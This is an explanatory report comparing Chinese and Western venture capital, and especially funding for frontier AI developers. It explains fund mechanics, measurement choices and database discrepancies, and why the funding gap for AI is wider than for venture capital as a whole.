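# Chinese and Western Venture Capital and the Funding of Frontier AI

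## What is venture capital, and why do frontier AI developers need so much of it?

Venture capital (VC) is money invested in young private companies in return for shares, usually through funds with a fixed life. Companies turn to it when banks would refuse them loans because they have no steady income, own little that a lender could seize, and may well fail. Investors accept the risk because shares in a company that succeeds can become worth many times what they cost. The United States has the largest venture market, followed by China.

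In both the United States and China, some of the biggest recent investments have gone to startups that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best-known American examples, and Moonshot is a Chinese one. These companies spend heavily on compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, which comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres.

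### How a venture fund works

A venture firm, called the general partner, runs the fund and picks the companies it invests in. Limited partners (LPs) supply nearly all the money and have no say in day-to-day decisions. They include pension funds, university endowments, rich families and sovereign wealth funds, and in China very often government bodies. According to the US trade association NVCA (2026), a fund usually lasts ten years, with an option to extend by a year or two. The general partner typically takes an annual fee of about 2 percent of the committed money, plus about 20 percent of profits above an agreed minimum return.

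An LP that commits $10 million pays it in installments, typically over three to five years, as the general partner finds companies to back and calls for the money. An LP that misses a call can forfeit its stake in the fund.

Startups raise money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product, and later rounds (Series A, B, C) pay for growth. The share price is negotiated anew in each round. In NVCA's example, an investor puts $10 million into a company that both sides value at $40 million before the investment. The company is then worth $50 million with the new cash, so the investor owns 20 percent. Each existing shareholder's percentage falls to four-fifths of what it was.

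If the same company later wants to raise $1 billion, again by selling only 20 percent, investors would have to agree that it was worth $4 billion before the round. A round this large therefore requires investors who have the cash and also believe that somebody will eventually pay well over $5 billion for the company.

That payment comes at the exit, a sale or stock market listing through which investors turn their shares into cash. The median US venture-backed company that listed in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture funding, a long time for a fund with a ten-year life. Some contracts also let investors cash out through a redemption clause, which obliges the startup, and sometimes its founder, to buy back the shares if the company misses a target.

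Exits also finance new funds, since LPs tend to meet new commitments with the money older funds return. The value of US exits fell by almost 90% between 2021 and 2024. LPs were then paying more into funds than they got back, and they cut their new commitments. NVCA attributes the later slump in US fundraising to this squeeze.

### Four ways to measure the money

A statement that one country has so much "venture capital" may rest on any of four quantities.

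| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Money that venture funds collect from LPs in a period | Investors who buy shares without using a venture fund |
| Uninvested commitments ("dry powder") | Money that LPs have promised and funds have not yet invested, at one date | The same investors |
| Deal value | The total invested in startups in a period | Whether the money came from a venture fund at all |
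| Exit value | What companies were worth when investors sold or listed them, in a period | Sales at undisclosed prices |

BDC's *dry powder*, a glossary entry from Canada's development bank, gives the example of a $100 million fund that has invested $80 million and has $20 million left. PitchBook, the data firm behind NVCA's statistics, counts a fund's full size as fundraising in the year it finally closes to new LPs. If this fund closed in 2023, all $100 million would count as fundraising for that year, while the $80 million would appear in deal value over the following years.

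Different measures of venture capital can give very different totals. American deal value in 2025 was nearly five times American fundraising, yet uninvested commitments hardly changed. NVCA attributes this mainly to direct investment by hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and corporations, which supplied between a quarter and a third of the money. That explains only part of the gap, because even without a third of the money, deal value would still be more than three times fundraising. NVCA also mentions reinvested proceeds and better exits. Comparing Chinese fundraising with American deal value could therefore mislead by a factor of nearly five simply because the two measures differ.

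Cross-border deals also complicate national totals. PitchBook assigns a fund to the country where it is registered and a deal to the country where the startup has its headquarters. If a US-registered fund buys shares in a Beijing startup, the money the fund raised counts toward American fundraising, and the purchase counts toward Chinese deal value.

Deal value is the best single measure of the size of a venture pool because it comes closest to what startups receive. In AI, however, it can overstate how much investors give up. A large cloud company may invest billions in a model developer that then commits much of the money to renting computers from the same company. The developer gets the computing, but much of the money returns to the investor. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30 percent of American AI deal value involves such arrangements.

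### The kinds of money in China

Chinese startups can raise money from investors that differ in currency and ownership. Dollar funds raise US dollars, mostly outside China, and have usually aimed to exit through a stock listing in New York or Hong Kong. Yuan funds raise yuan, mostly in China.

Government guidance funds are state investment funds that put public money into favoured industries, often through other funds. According to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), most take the same legal form as a private venture fund, but a government agency acts as general partner and keeps a veto over investments. The agency's share of the money comes from taxes and land sales, and the limited partners are often state-owned companies and state-run banks. Many of the funds are told to invest locally or in particular industries, so their managers, unlike private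 managers, may weigh jobs and local growth against financial return.

Corporate investors are established companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, that buy stakes with their own money. They have no limited partners to repay and no ten-year deadline for selling their stakes, and those that run data centres can offer computing power as well as cash.

These categories overlap, which affects the statistics. Beraja and colleagues found that 73 percent of the money that guidance funds invest passes through intermediate funds before it reaches a company. A privately managed yuan fund may therefore be investing state money. The same yuan can also count twice in fundraising totals, once when it enters the guidance fund and again when it enters the next fund, but it counts only once in deal value.

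### Why frontier developers need so much

Most software startups can begin cheaply. NVCA recounts that after Amazon began renting out its computers in 2006, founders could rent computing power for thousands of dollars a month instead of buying millions of dollars' worth of equipment. They could then release a rough product and raise more money if customers liked it.

A frontier AI developer has to spend heavily before it has a model to sell. It first has to pay researchers and run a long series of smaller experiments, many of which fail. The training run, the computation that produces the model, then occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer has to secure those chips before the run begins. A half-finished run gives it very little to sell. When the model goes on sale, rivals are usually preparing better ones, so the developer has to start work on a larger successor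 before the current model has earned back its cost.

Developers that succeed can earn very large revenues. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $8.9 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Most of that loss was an accounting effect, because a rise in the company's value forced it to revalue notes that investors held (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its cash flow over the six months was positive, at $3.9 billion, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

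So Anthropic could pay its bills in 2026, but it needed capital to back its commitments to buy compute. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, about 25 years of revenue at the first-half rate. A month earlier, Dina (2026) had reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that the company had committed to $518 billion of compute that it largely could not cancel, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts. Anthropic can afford either sum only if its revenue keeps growing very fast, as it did in 2025, when it rose twelvefold. Suppliers that build data centres years ahead presumably want a customer that can pay even if sales disappoint, and a large amount of shareholders' money gives them some assurance of that.

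An ordinary venture fund cannot provide sums on this scale because it has to spread its risk across many companies. About a third of early-stage investments end in total loss, according to research that NVCA cites. In a typical successful fund, the best one to three investments may return more than all the others combined, and nobody can reliably pick them in advance.

LPs write diversification requirements into the contract. The model agreement published by ILPA (2020), an association of limited partners, calls for a diversified portfolio and caps the share of commitments that may go into any one company, unless a committee of investors consents to more. It leaves the percentage to the parties. Ten percent is a common choice. O'Reilly's *Terms of Fund Investment* uses that figure, so a $100 million fund may put at most $10 million into one company.

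The median US venture fund that closed in 2025 had $26 million, and the largest fund in NVCA's figures had $4.6 billion. If each could put at most 10 percent of its money into one company, the median fund could invest $2.6 million and the largest $460 million. OpenAI has taken a single investment of $40 billion. Matching that with venture funds alone would have required 87 funds the size of the largest, each investing its maximum.

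Fund managers can get around the cap by setting up a special purpose vehicle, a separate entity that collects money for one company, or by inviting their LPs to buy shares directly alongside the fund. But much of the money in the largest rounds comes from outside the venture industry. Investors other than venture funds took part in about 30 percent of American deals in 2025, and those deals accounted for 83 percent of the money invested. Sovereign wealth funds took part in seven of the ten largest deals. Frontier developers can therefore raise money from a much wider pool than venture funds alone, which is another reason to compare countries by deal value.

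### From the size of the pool to the quality of the model

A common estimate puts the Chinese venture pool at about 20 to 40 percent of the American one. If a smaller pool leads to smaller funding rounds, Chinese developers can buy less compute and might therefore build weaker models. For example, if the Chinese pool were 30 percent as large and investors divided it in the same proportions, a Chinese developer would raise $3 billion where its American counterpart raised $10 billion. At equal prices, it could rent 30 percent as much compute.

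Ten companies took 30 percent of the money in the American venture market in 2025. A smaller market could produce rounds of the same size if its investors put an even larger share into a few developers, leaving less for other companies. A Chinese developer may also have little need of venture investors, since guidance funds, a rich parent company, a stock market listing or its own customers might pay for training instead. If those sources are large enough, the size of the venture pool is a poor measure of what Chinese developers can spend.

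A developer can turn money into compute only if someone is willing and able to sell it chips. The US government restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. If those restrictions are effective, a Chinese developer with twice the money might get only slightly more compute, and closing the funding gap would change little. If many restricted chips still reach China, or if Chinese chips are good enough, money matters more.

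The same amount of compute can also produce models of different quality. A developer with more efficient training methods needs less compute to reach a given level, and one that follows close behind the leaders can learn from what they publish and avoid repeating some of their failed experiments. A shortage of compute might then delay a developer by some months rather than make its models lastingly worse.

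Model quality can also attract funding, because investors prefer to back developers whose models are already good. Even a close correlation between funding and model quality would therefore not prove that the funding made the models good.

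## Is Chinese venture capital 20 to 40 percent as large as American?

The estimate that China's venture pool is 20 to 40 percent as large as America's is a rule of thumb. People usually cite it without a year, measure or database, and no original study behind it is easy to find. Measured by deal value, it is about right as an average, since Chinese startups raised about 30 percent as much as American ones from the start of 2020 to the middle of 2026. But it is too high for recent years. The ratio stayed near 40 percent from 2021 to 2023, then fell to 27 percent in 2024, 17 percent in 2025 and 14 percent in the first half of 2026.

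Those figures all come from PitchBook. Other counts of Chinese investment are much lower or much higher, so it is less certain that the true ratio is now below 20 percent than that it has fallen a long way.

### Deal value since 2020

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG publishes PitchBook's figures for both countries every quarter. The table shows totals of the quarterly figures in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026).

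| Period | China ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 96.8 | 176.1 | 55 |
| 2021 | 146.1 | 358.6 | 41 |
| 2022 | 93.7 | 236.5 | 40 |
| 2023 | 66.8 | 166.2 | 40 |
| 2024 | 58.2 | 215.2 | 27 |
| 2025 | 54.1 | 319.2 | 17 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 22.5 | 268.9 | 8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 35.1 | 144.9 | 24 |
| First half of 2026 | 57.6 | 413.8 | 14 |

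Between 2021 and 2023, deal value fell by about 54 percent in both markets, so the ratio hardly changed. It has fallen since then mostly because American investment boomed. Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese deal value fell by another 19 percent, while American deal value rose by 92 percent. If American investment had stayed at its 2023 level, the Chinese total for 2025 would still have been 33 percent of it, within the common estimate of 20 to 40 percent.

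The ratio can fall even when Chinese startups are raising more money. This happened in the first half of 2026, when they raised more than in all of 2025. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), a PitchBook note published that May, describes a broad slowdown in Chinese venture capital, with AI taking a growing share of the total. But the second quarter, which was under way when the note was published, turned out to be China's strongest since the end of 2021.

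KPMG's series starts in 2020. The evidence for earlier years is patchier, but it suggests that the ratio was once well above the common estimate. China Innovation Watch (2025) reports figures from Dealroom, a European data firm, that put China's share of global venture capital at a peak of 31 percent in 2016 and at 6 percent in 2025. American startups raised at most the other 69 percent in 2016, so by Dealroom's count Chinese venture capital was at least 45 percent as large as American that year. The ratio was probably a good deal higher, because startups in Europe and the rest of Asia also raised money.

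Chinese companies also used to raise many more of the world's largest rounds. In the third quarter of 2017, mainland companies raised five of the ten largest, according to a KPMG report cited in China Daily's *China continues robust VC financings in Q3* (2017). In the last quarter of 2025, American companies raised nine of the ten, and KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026) lists no Chinese round above $867 million.

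American deal value was $98.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $515.8 billion over the first nine months of the year (NVCA, 2026). KPMG (2026) gives no Chinese total for the third quarter in its Asia summary. It reports only that China's market "continued to regain momentum" while investment across Asia eased from the previous quarter.

By PitchBook's count, Chinese venture capital was very probably less than 20 percent as large as American in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese startups raised $35.1 billion again in the third quarter, the ratio would be 18 percent. To reach 20 percent, they would have needed about $45.6 billion, more than in any other quarter since 2020. All of Asia raised $50.8 billion in the second quarter and less in the third, so China would have had to take nearly all of the region's money.

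### How much the ratio swings

A single quarter is a poor guide to the relative size of the two markets. Over the 26 quarters from early 2020 to mid-2026, the ratio of Chinese to American venture capital ranged from 8 percent (the first quarter of 2026) to 80 percent (the last quarter of 2020). It was between 20 and 40 percent in only 11 quarters. It was above 40 percent in 12, most recently in early 2024, and below 20 percent in three, all since the start of 2025.

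One company can account for much of the movement in the ratio. OpenAI closed a $122 billion round in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice what all Chinese startups combined raised in 2025. PitchBook counts the whole round in that quarter. If OpenAI had closed it in the second quarter instead, the ratio would have been 15 percent in the first quarter and 13 percent in the second, rather than 8 and 24.

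Large rounds have had the same effect on Chinese totals. In the third quarter of 2017, mainland companies raised $10.2 billion. The news aggregator Toutiao and the electric carmaker BAIC BJEV accounted for $3.6 billion of that, or 35 percent.

PitchBook also keeps revising its figures after a quarter ends. KPMG's January 2026 edition put American deal value for the last quarter of 2025 at $91.15 billion, and the July edition cut this to $73.4 billion. The July edition gives $17.1 billion for China, which is 19 percent of the first American figure and 23 percent of the second. The revision to the American figure is therefore enough to move the ratio for that quarter from just below the 20 to 40 percent range to inside it.

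The reported world total for the same quarter fell from $138.1 billion in January to $128.6 billion in April, in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), and then rose to $131.2 billion in July.

Annual totals are steadier because many of these revisions cancel out. Between the January and July editions, the world total for the second quarter of 2025 rose by 13 percent, but the total for the whole year fell by less than 1 percent, from $512 billion to $508 billion. A twelve-month total is therefore a better basis for comparison than the latest quarter. In the year to June 2026, Chinese startups raised $89.8 billion, 16 percent of the $557.4 billion that American startups raised.

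### Leaving out the largest rounds

The headline figure for American venture capital in 2025 combines what NVCA describes as two markets, an AI market with a few enormous rounds and a fairly ordinary market for everything else. Megadeals, or rounds of $100 million or more, made up 3.2 percent of American deals that year and 67 percent of the money. Without the 487 megadeals, the market comes to about $105 billion, which NVCA compares to 2019 or early 2020.

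A few giant rounds are poor evidence of how easily a typical startup can raise money, which is one reason to leave them out of the American total when comparing it with China's. The result depends heavily on whether one also leaves out the largest Chinese rounds.

GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026) gives the total raised by American startups in the first quarter of 2026, as first published, as $267.2 billion. Five companies took $195.6 billion of that, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), leaving $71.6 billion for all the others. Chinese startups raised $22.5 billion, which is 8 percent of the full American total and 31 percent of the total without those five companies. The second figure is near the middle of the common estimate of 20 to 40 percent.

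That comparison overstates China's relative size because the Chinese total still includes China's largest rounds. KPMG's list of the largest rounds in the second quarter of 2026 shows how much this matters. The three largest American rounds, by Anthropic, Project Prometheus and Anduril, totaled $82 billion. The three largest Chinese rounds, by DeepSeek, ByteDance and StepFun, totaled $12.9 billion.

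| Calculation | China ($ billion) | United States ($ billion) | Ratio (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all rounds | 54.1 | 319.2 | 17 |
| 2025, without American megadeals | 54.1 | 105 | 52 |
| First quarter of 2026, all rounds | 22.5 | 267.2 | 8 |
| The same, without the five largest American rounds | 22.5 | 71.6 | 31 |
| Second quarter of 2026, all rounds | 35.1 | 144.9 | 24 |
| The same, without the three largest American rounds | 35.1 | 62.9 | 56 |
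| The same, without the three largest rounds in each country | 22.2 | 62.9 | 35 |

Removing the three largest rounds from the American total alone raises Chinese venture capital to 56 percent of American. Removing the three largest from each country is fairer and gives 35 percent. That is still higher than the ratio of the full totals, because the three largest rounds took 57 percent of the American money and 37 percent of the Chinese. One quarter is limited evidence, but this fits NVCA's picture of an American boom in which most startups had no part.

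Excluding the giant rounds also assumes that none of that money would otherwise have gone to other American startups. Some of Anthropic's investors would presumably have backed other American startups if Anthropic had not wanted their money. The remaining $62.9 billion therefore probably understates what the American market could have supplied to other companies.

For the funding of frontier models, the calculation removes the very rounds that matter most. It is more informative to compare them directly. China's three largest rounds of the second quarter came to 16 percent of America's three largest, well below the 24 percent for the two markets as a whole. (Not all six companies train frontier models, and ByteDance is a large established business, so this is only a rough guide.)

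There is a better case for subtracting investment that returns to the investor as payment for computing. NVCA puts this at up to 30 percent of American AI deal value, which would be about $67 billion in 2025. Subtracting all of that from the American total raises the year's ratio from 17 to 21 percent, just inside the common estimate. But 30 percent is the top of the range, and Chinese cloud companies also invest in developers that rent their computers, so a full correction on both sides would probably raise the ratio by less.

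### Why the databases disagree

Databases differ far more about China than about the world as a whole. CB Insights, another data firm, counted $698.3 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian business daily Kommersant. KPMG's figures for the first two quarters, plus the $170.9 billion for the third in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), come to $731.2 billion, which is within 5 percent of CB Insights' total. OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for about a third of CB Insights' total, and databases are unlikely to miss such well-known rounds.

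Dealroom counted $6.9 billion of venture investment in China in the first quarter of 2025, and PitchBook counted $11.4 billion. Chinese statistics can be far higher. TMTPost's *前三季度中国股权投资市场投资超9300亿元，AI与机器人领域投资暴涨超200%* cites China's state broadcaster, which reported 936.4 billion yuan of investment for the first nine months of 2026, up 27.5 percent on a year earlier. That growth rate implies about 734 billion yuan ($102 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar) for the same months of 2025, for which PitchBook counted $37 billion.

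| Period | Who counted | Chinese total ($ billion) | Percentage of PitchBook's US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Dealroom | 6.9 | 8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | PitchBook | 11.4 | 13 |
| First nine months of 2025 | PitchBook | 37.0 | 15 |
| First nine months of 2025 | Chinese market figures, as carried by TMTPost | about 102 | 41 |

Private equity is probably the main reason the Chinese figure is so high. The figure covers what Chinese statisticians call the equity investment market, which includes both venture capital and private equity, in which investors buy stakes in more mature companies. If a private equity firm is the only investor in a round, PitchBook puts the round in a separate category and KPMG leaves it out. The 41 percent therefore compares Chinese venture capital and private equity with American venture capital alone. A like-for-like comparison would also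 include American private equity, which would lower the ratio. Mismatches like this could easily keep people citing the 20 to 40 percent estimate. The Chinese figure for the first nine months of 2026 is about 27 percent of the American venture total.

**State and corporate investors** are a less obvious cause. PitchBook counts money from almost any outside investor, including companies and public institutions. Its Chinese total includes DeepSeek's $7.4 billion round, a significant part of which came from a national AI investment fund (KPMG, 2026). The count can still exclude state money indirectly. If a chip factory's sole investor is a government fund that PitchBook classes as private equity, the deal would appear in the Chinese statistics but not in KPMG's.

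Narrowing the definition to exclude corporate money would affect the American total dramatically. Rounds with at least one corporate investor made up $237.9 billion of the $268.9 billion that American startups raised in the first quarter of 2026. Only $31 billion came from rounds with no corporate investor at all. (KPMG counts the whole of each round here, and the corporations themselves supplied only part of the money.)

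**Undisclosed rounds** probably make PitchBook's Chinese total too low. Chinese startups often announce that they have raised "several hundred million yuan", or give no amount, so a database has to estimate the sum or leave it out. It may also miss small rounds that only the Chinese press reports. The Chinese statistics include 9,195 investments for the first nine months of 2026, or about 3,065 a quarter, while PitchBook found 2,676 venture deals in all of Asia in the second quarter. Some of the difference is due to private equity deals, which the Chinese statistics also count. But these are fewer and larger than venture deals, so PitchBook probably misses a fair number of small Chinese rounds. Missing small rounds lowers the total deal value much less than the number of deals.

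**Borders** make a smaller difference. Some sources count only mainland China, as KPMG did in 2017, while others include Hong Kong, Macau and sometimes Taiwan. KPMG's Asian total for the second quarter of 2026 includes about $9 billion for markets other than China, India, Japan and Australia. Adding all of this to the Chinese total would raise the ratio from 24 to 31 percent, but the actual effect would be smaller because much of the money belongs to places such as Singapore and South Korea. A startup also drops out of the Chinese total if it moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, even if most of its engineers stay in Beijing.

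**Exchange rates** matter when a source reports in yuan. The 936.4 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026 is about $140 billion, or 27 percent of the American total, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in October 2026. At the 7.2 used above for 2025, it is about $130 billion, or 25 percent. Market rates understate how much Chinese labour a yuan can buy, but they are the right rates for imported chips.

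Definitions of a startup can also be loose. CB Insights' European total for the third quarter of 2026 includes $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club, which was founded in 1892.

The rule of thumb could still hold for 2025 if PitchBook modestly undercounted Chinese investment. If it caught all American investment but missed 15 percent of Chinese investment, the true ratio for the year would be 20 percent. For the first half of 2026, the same ratio would mean it had missed about 30 percent. Both are possible, but Dealroom's count is lower than PitchBook's, and PitchBook also misses some American deals. The upper half of the range is much harder to defend. For the ratio to reach 40 percent in 2025, Chinese startups would have to have raised $128 billion, well over twice what PitchBook found.

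### Fundraising

Venture funds outside the United States have also been raising much less money from their limited partners. Chinese funds can have raised no more than the difference between KPMG's fundraising totals for the world and for the United States.

In the first half of 2026, American funds raised $72.4 billion and funds in all other countries raised $26.4 billion, so Chinese funds raised at most 36 percent as much as American funds. To reach even 20 percent, they would have needed more than half of the non-American total, which also includes Europe, India and Japan. That is possible, but the ratio was more likely around 20 percent, the bottom of the common estimate, or lower.

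In 2020, funds outside the United States raised $161.9 billion and American funds raised $94.1 billion. By 2025, fundraising had dropped 56 percent outside the United States, to $71 billion, and 20 percent for American funds, to $74.9 billion. China clearly accounted for part of the drop outside the United States. By 2024, Chinese venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

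Fundraising figures need even more caution than deal value. One large fund can greatly increase a half-year's total, since all its money counts at the final close. In the first nine months of 2026, funds of $500 million or more made up 6 percent of the American funds that closed but raised 78 percent of the money. PitchBook's fundraising totals also leave out self-described growth funds, which may include some of the large Chinese state funds. KPMG assigns a fund to the country where its investment team works, so it counts a dollar fund with a team in Beijing as Chinese, wherever the fund is legally based.

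Comparing one country's deal value with the other's fundraising gives a meaningless ratio. Chinese deal value in 2025 was 72 percent of American fundraising, and a reader who missed the change of measure would think the two markets were nearly equal in size.

### Adding Europe

Some comparisons set China against "the West" as a whole, but most of the Western money is American. European startups raised $81.4 billion in 2024 and $85.3 billion in 2025, according to KPMG's January 2026 edition, so American startups accounted for 79 percent of the combined American and European total in 2025. Adding Europe lowers the Chinese ratio for that year from 17 to 13 percent.

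The Chinese and European venture capital markets are much closer in size to each other than to the American market. European startups raised 58 percent more than Chinese startups in 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 they raised $25.6 billion while Chinese startups raised $35.1 billion. No European AI company has matched DeepSeek's $7.4 billion in a single round. Europe's largest round in the third quarter was $3.5 billion, raised by the French developer Mistral.

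## How much wider is the gap for AI alone?

The funding gap between Chinese and American startups is about three times as wide in AI as in venture capital generally. In 2025 Chinese AI companies raised between 4 and 7 percent as much as American ones, depending on the source, while Chinese startups in all industries raised 17 percent as much. Chinese AI funding has grown very fast in 2026, but so has American AI funding, and the ratio has probably risen only a little.

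### What the main estimates count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures, from the data firm Quid, cover venture capital and private equity rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude acquisitions, minority stakes and stock market listings.

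The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds a smaller gap. Its *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports investment of $194 billion in American companies and $13.9 billion in Chinese ones, or 14 to 1. The paper uses data from another firm, Preqin, and counts only venture capital, including investments by the venture arms of large companies. It identifies AI companies by combining Preqin's industry categories with an automated keyword search of company descriptions.

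The two sources differ by only $1.5 billion on China but by $92 billion on the United States. Private equity probably explains much of the American difference. Quid's total for American AI companies is 90 percent of PitchBook's total for venture capital in American startups across all industries.

PitchBook's AI figures give a ratio of about 20 to 1, which is between the other two. Tng and George put Chinese AI deal value at $10.5 billion in 2025. AI companies took about 65 percent of American deal value that year, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), which comes to roughly $207 billion.

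American startups have raised about $380 billion in AI venture capital since 2023, according to *The Great Divide*, an article from the consultancy BCG (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026). Tng and George's Chinese figures from 2023 to 12 April 2026 add up to $38.4 billion, about a tenth as much.

That ratio is probably too high, because $380 billion looks low for the whole period. SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026) reports that American AI companies raised $355.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. BCG may have collected its data before the largest rounds of the spring. It also starts from investments by venture funds, which would leave out much of the money from corporations and sovereign wealth funds.

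| Source | Period | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Quid data) | 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 4 |
| PitchBook | 2025 | about 207 | 10.5 | 5 |
| OECD (Preqin data) | 2025 | 194 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Lang and colleagues for the US, Tng and George for China | 2023 to early 2026 | about 380 | 38.4 | 10 |

All of these figures depend on what counts as an AI company, and there is no agreed definition. The OECD classes 61 percent of the world's venture capital in 2025 as AI investment. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts the share at just over a quarter. PitchBook defines AI so broadly that its list of the largest Chinese AI deals since 2023 includes $2 billion for Rokid, which makes augmented reality glasses, and $1.5 billion for Avatr, which makes electric cars.

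A narrower definition would therefore shrink both totals, and the Chinese one might shrink more. Only $4.2 billion of PitchBook's Chinese AI total for 2025 went to software companies, which presumably include the model developers. For generative AI, the branch that produces text, images and code, Stanford HAI counts $163.6 billion of investment in the United States and $1.5 billion in China, a ratio of about 110 to 1.

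The exact ratio for generative AI is unreliable. The OECD's worldwide figure for generative AI is $35.3 billion, less than the single $40 billion investment in OpenAI that year, apparently because the OECD classifies several model developers as IT infrastructure. The Chinese total is also so small that Moonshot's $700 million round in January 2026 could have increased it by almost half if the deal had closed a month earlier. Still, the funding gap is very likely wider for model developers than for AI companies as a whole.

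China's AI total is much closer to Europe's. The OECD reports $15.8 billion for the European Union and $13.8 billion for the United Kingdom, so together they raised more than twice as much as China. Three deals supplied about half of the UK total. Quid reports only $5.9 billion for the UK and $20.9 billion for Europe, which again puts Europe ahead of China.

### Why the AI gap is wider

In 2025, Chinese venture deal value was 17 percent of American deal value. The gap was wider for AI because AI took only 19.6 percent of deal value in China, compared with about 65 percent in the United States. The Chinese share was therefore 30 percent of the American share. Multiplying 17 percent by 30 percent gives about 5 percent, the PitchBook ratio for AI in the table.

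By the same figures, Chinese startups outside AI raised about $43.6 billion in 2025, 39 percent of the roughly $112 billion that American startups outside AI raised. So the common estimate of 20 to 40 percent still described the rest of the venture market fairly well.

China's AI share is low partly because other industries have been attracting more money. The OECD attributes the share's flat trend to growth in non-AI venture investment in energy, raw materials and utilities, and in transport. The government favours many of these industries, and investors who fund them have less left for model developers.

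In the United States, a few model developers account for much of AI's share. The five largest AI deals worldwide in 2025 came to almost $63 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture capital by the OECD's count. These deals explain only part of the gap. Even if all five went to American companies, removing them would leave an American total of $131 billion, more than nine times the Chinese total.

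The United States also has many more AI companies. Quid counts 1,953 American AI companies that received their first funding in 2025 and 161 Chinese ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. It may miss a good many in China, since PitchBook recorded 1,013 Chinese AI deals that year. (The two counts measure different things, because many of those deals were later rounds for companies that already had investors.)

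A typical Chinese AI startup that finds investors can apparently raise about as much as its counterparts elsewhere. The median Chinese AI deal was $5.6 million in 2025, according to Tng and George, and the OECD's median for the whole world was $5 million. But China has fewer funded AI startups, and until 2026 it had almost no rounds of more than $1 billion.

Foreign money widens the gap further. Investors based in the United States put $124 billion into AI in 2025, according to the OECD, and those based in China put in $17.2 billion, a ratio of 7 to 1. The ratio for money received by AI companies was twice as large, because American companies took in far more than American investors put into AI worldwide, while Chinese companies took in less than Chinese investors put in.

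These investor figures are rough because the OECD divides each deal equally among the investors' countries, whatever each investor paid, and could not identify a country for about $36 billion. But they suggest that American developers' access to foreign capital accounts for a substantial part of their lead.

### How China lost its lead

In 2017 Chinese AI startups raised about 26 percent more than American ones. CB Insights counted $15.2 billion of investment in AI startups worldwide that year, 48 percent of it in China and 38 percent in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s AI startups scored more funding than America’s last year* (2018). Those shares come to about $7.3 billion and $5.8 billion.

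China's lead came from a small number of very large rounds. According to Machine Learning Times, China had only 9 percent of the deals while the United States had 50 percent, so the average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one. Much of the money went into computer vision, software that recognises faces and objects in images, and the face recognition company Face++ raised the largest round in that field (Synced, *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, 2018).

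Investors also favoured self-driving cars. From 2012 to 2022, AI companies in transport raised $147.4 billion worldwide, more than those in any other industry, and American and Chinese companies received 94 percent of it. China's early strength in AI funding is therefore weak evidence of how readily its investors would fund large language models, which had hardly any commercial use at the time.

PitchBook's figures show Chinese AI funding rising until 2021 and then collapsing.

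| Year | Chinese AI deal value ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.6 |
| 2017 | 11.5 |
| 2018 | 17.9 |
| 2019 | 10.6 |
| 2020 | 16.5 |
| 2021 | 23.3 |
| 2022 | 12.1 |
| 2023 | 7.8 |
| 2024 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 10.5 |

Chinese funding fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, just as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off the American boom. The value of early-stage deals fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, which left fewer young companies that could later raise large rounds.

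Chinese AI startups raised slightly less in 2025 than in 2017, so almost all of the reversal since 2017 comes from American growth. CB Insights counted $40 billion of American AI venture capital in 2023 and $76 billion in 2024 (Ning, 2025, *China's VC Investment in AI Lags Far Behind US*). For China, it counted only $5.2 billion in 2024 (Zhang, 2025). By this one firm's count, Chinese AI funding fell from 126 percent of American funding in 2017 to 7 percent in 2024. CB Insights may have changed its definition of an AI startup in those seven years, but that could hardly produce a swing that large.

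Other sources give higher Chinese totals for 2024. PitchBook puts the total at $11 billion, and the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO puts it at $14 billion. Even Zero2IPO's total is only 18 percent of CB Insights' American figure.

The gap widened again in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment grew by 160 percent in the United States and 32 percent in China. These growth rates imply that the 2025 ratio of 23 to 1 was up from about 12 to 1 in 2024.

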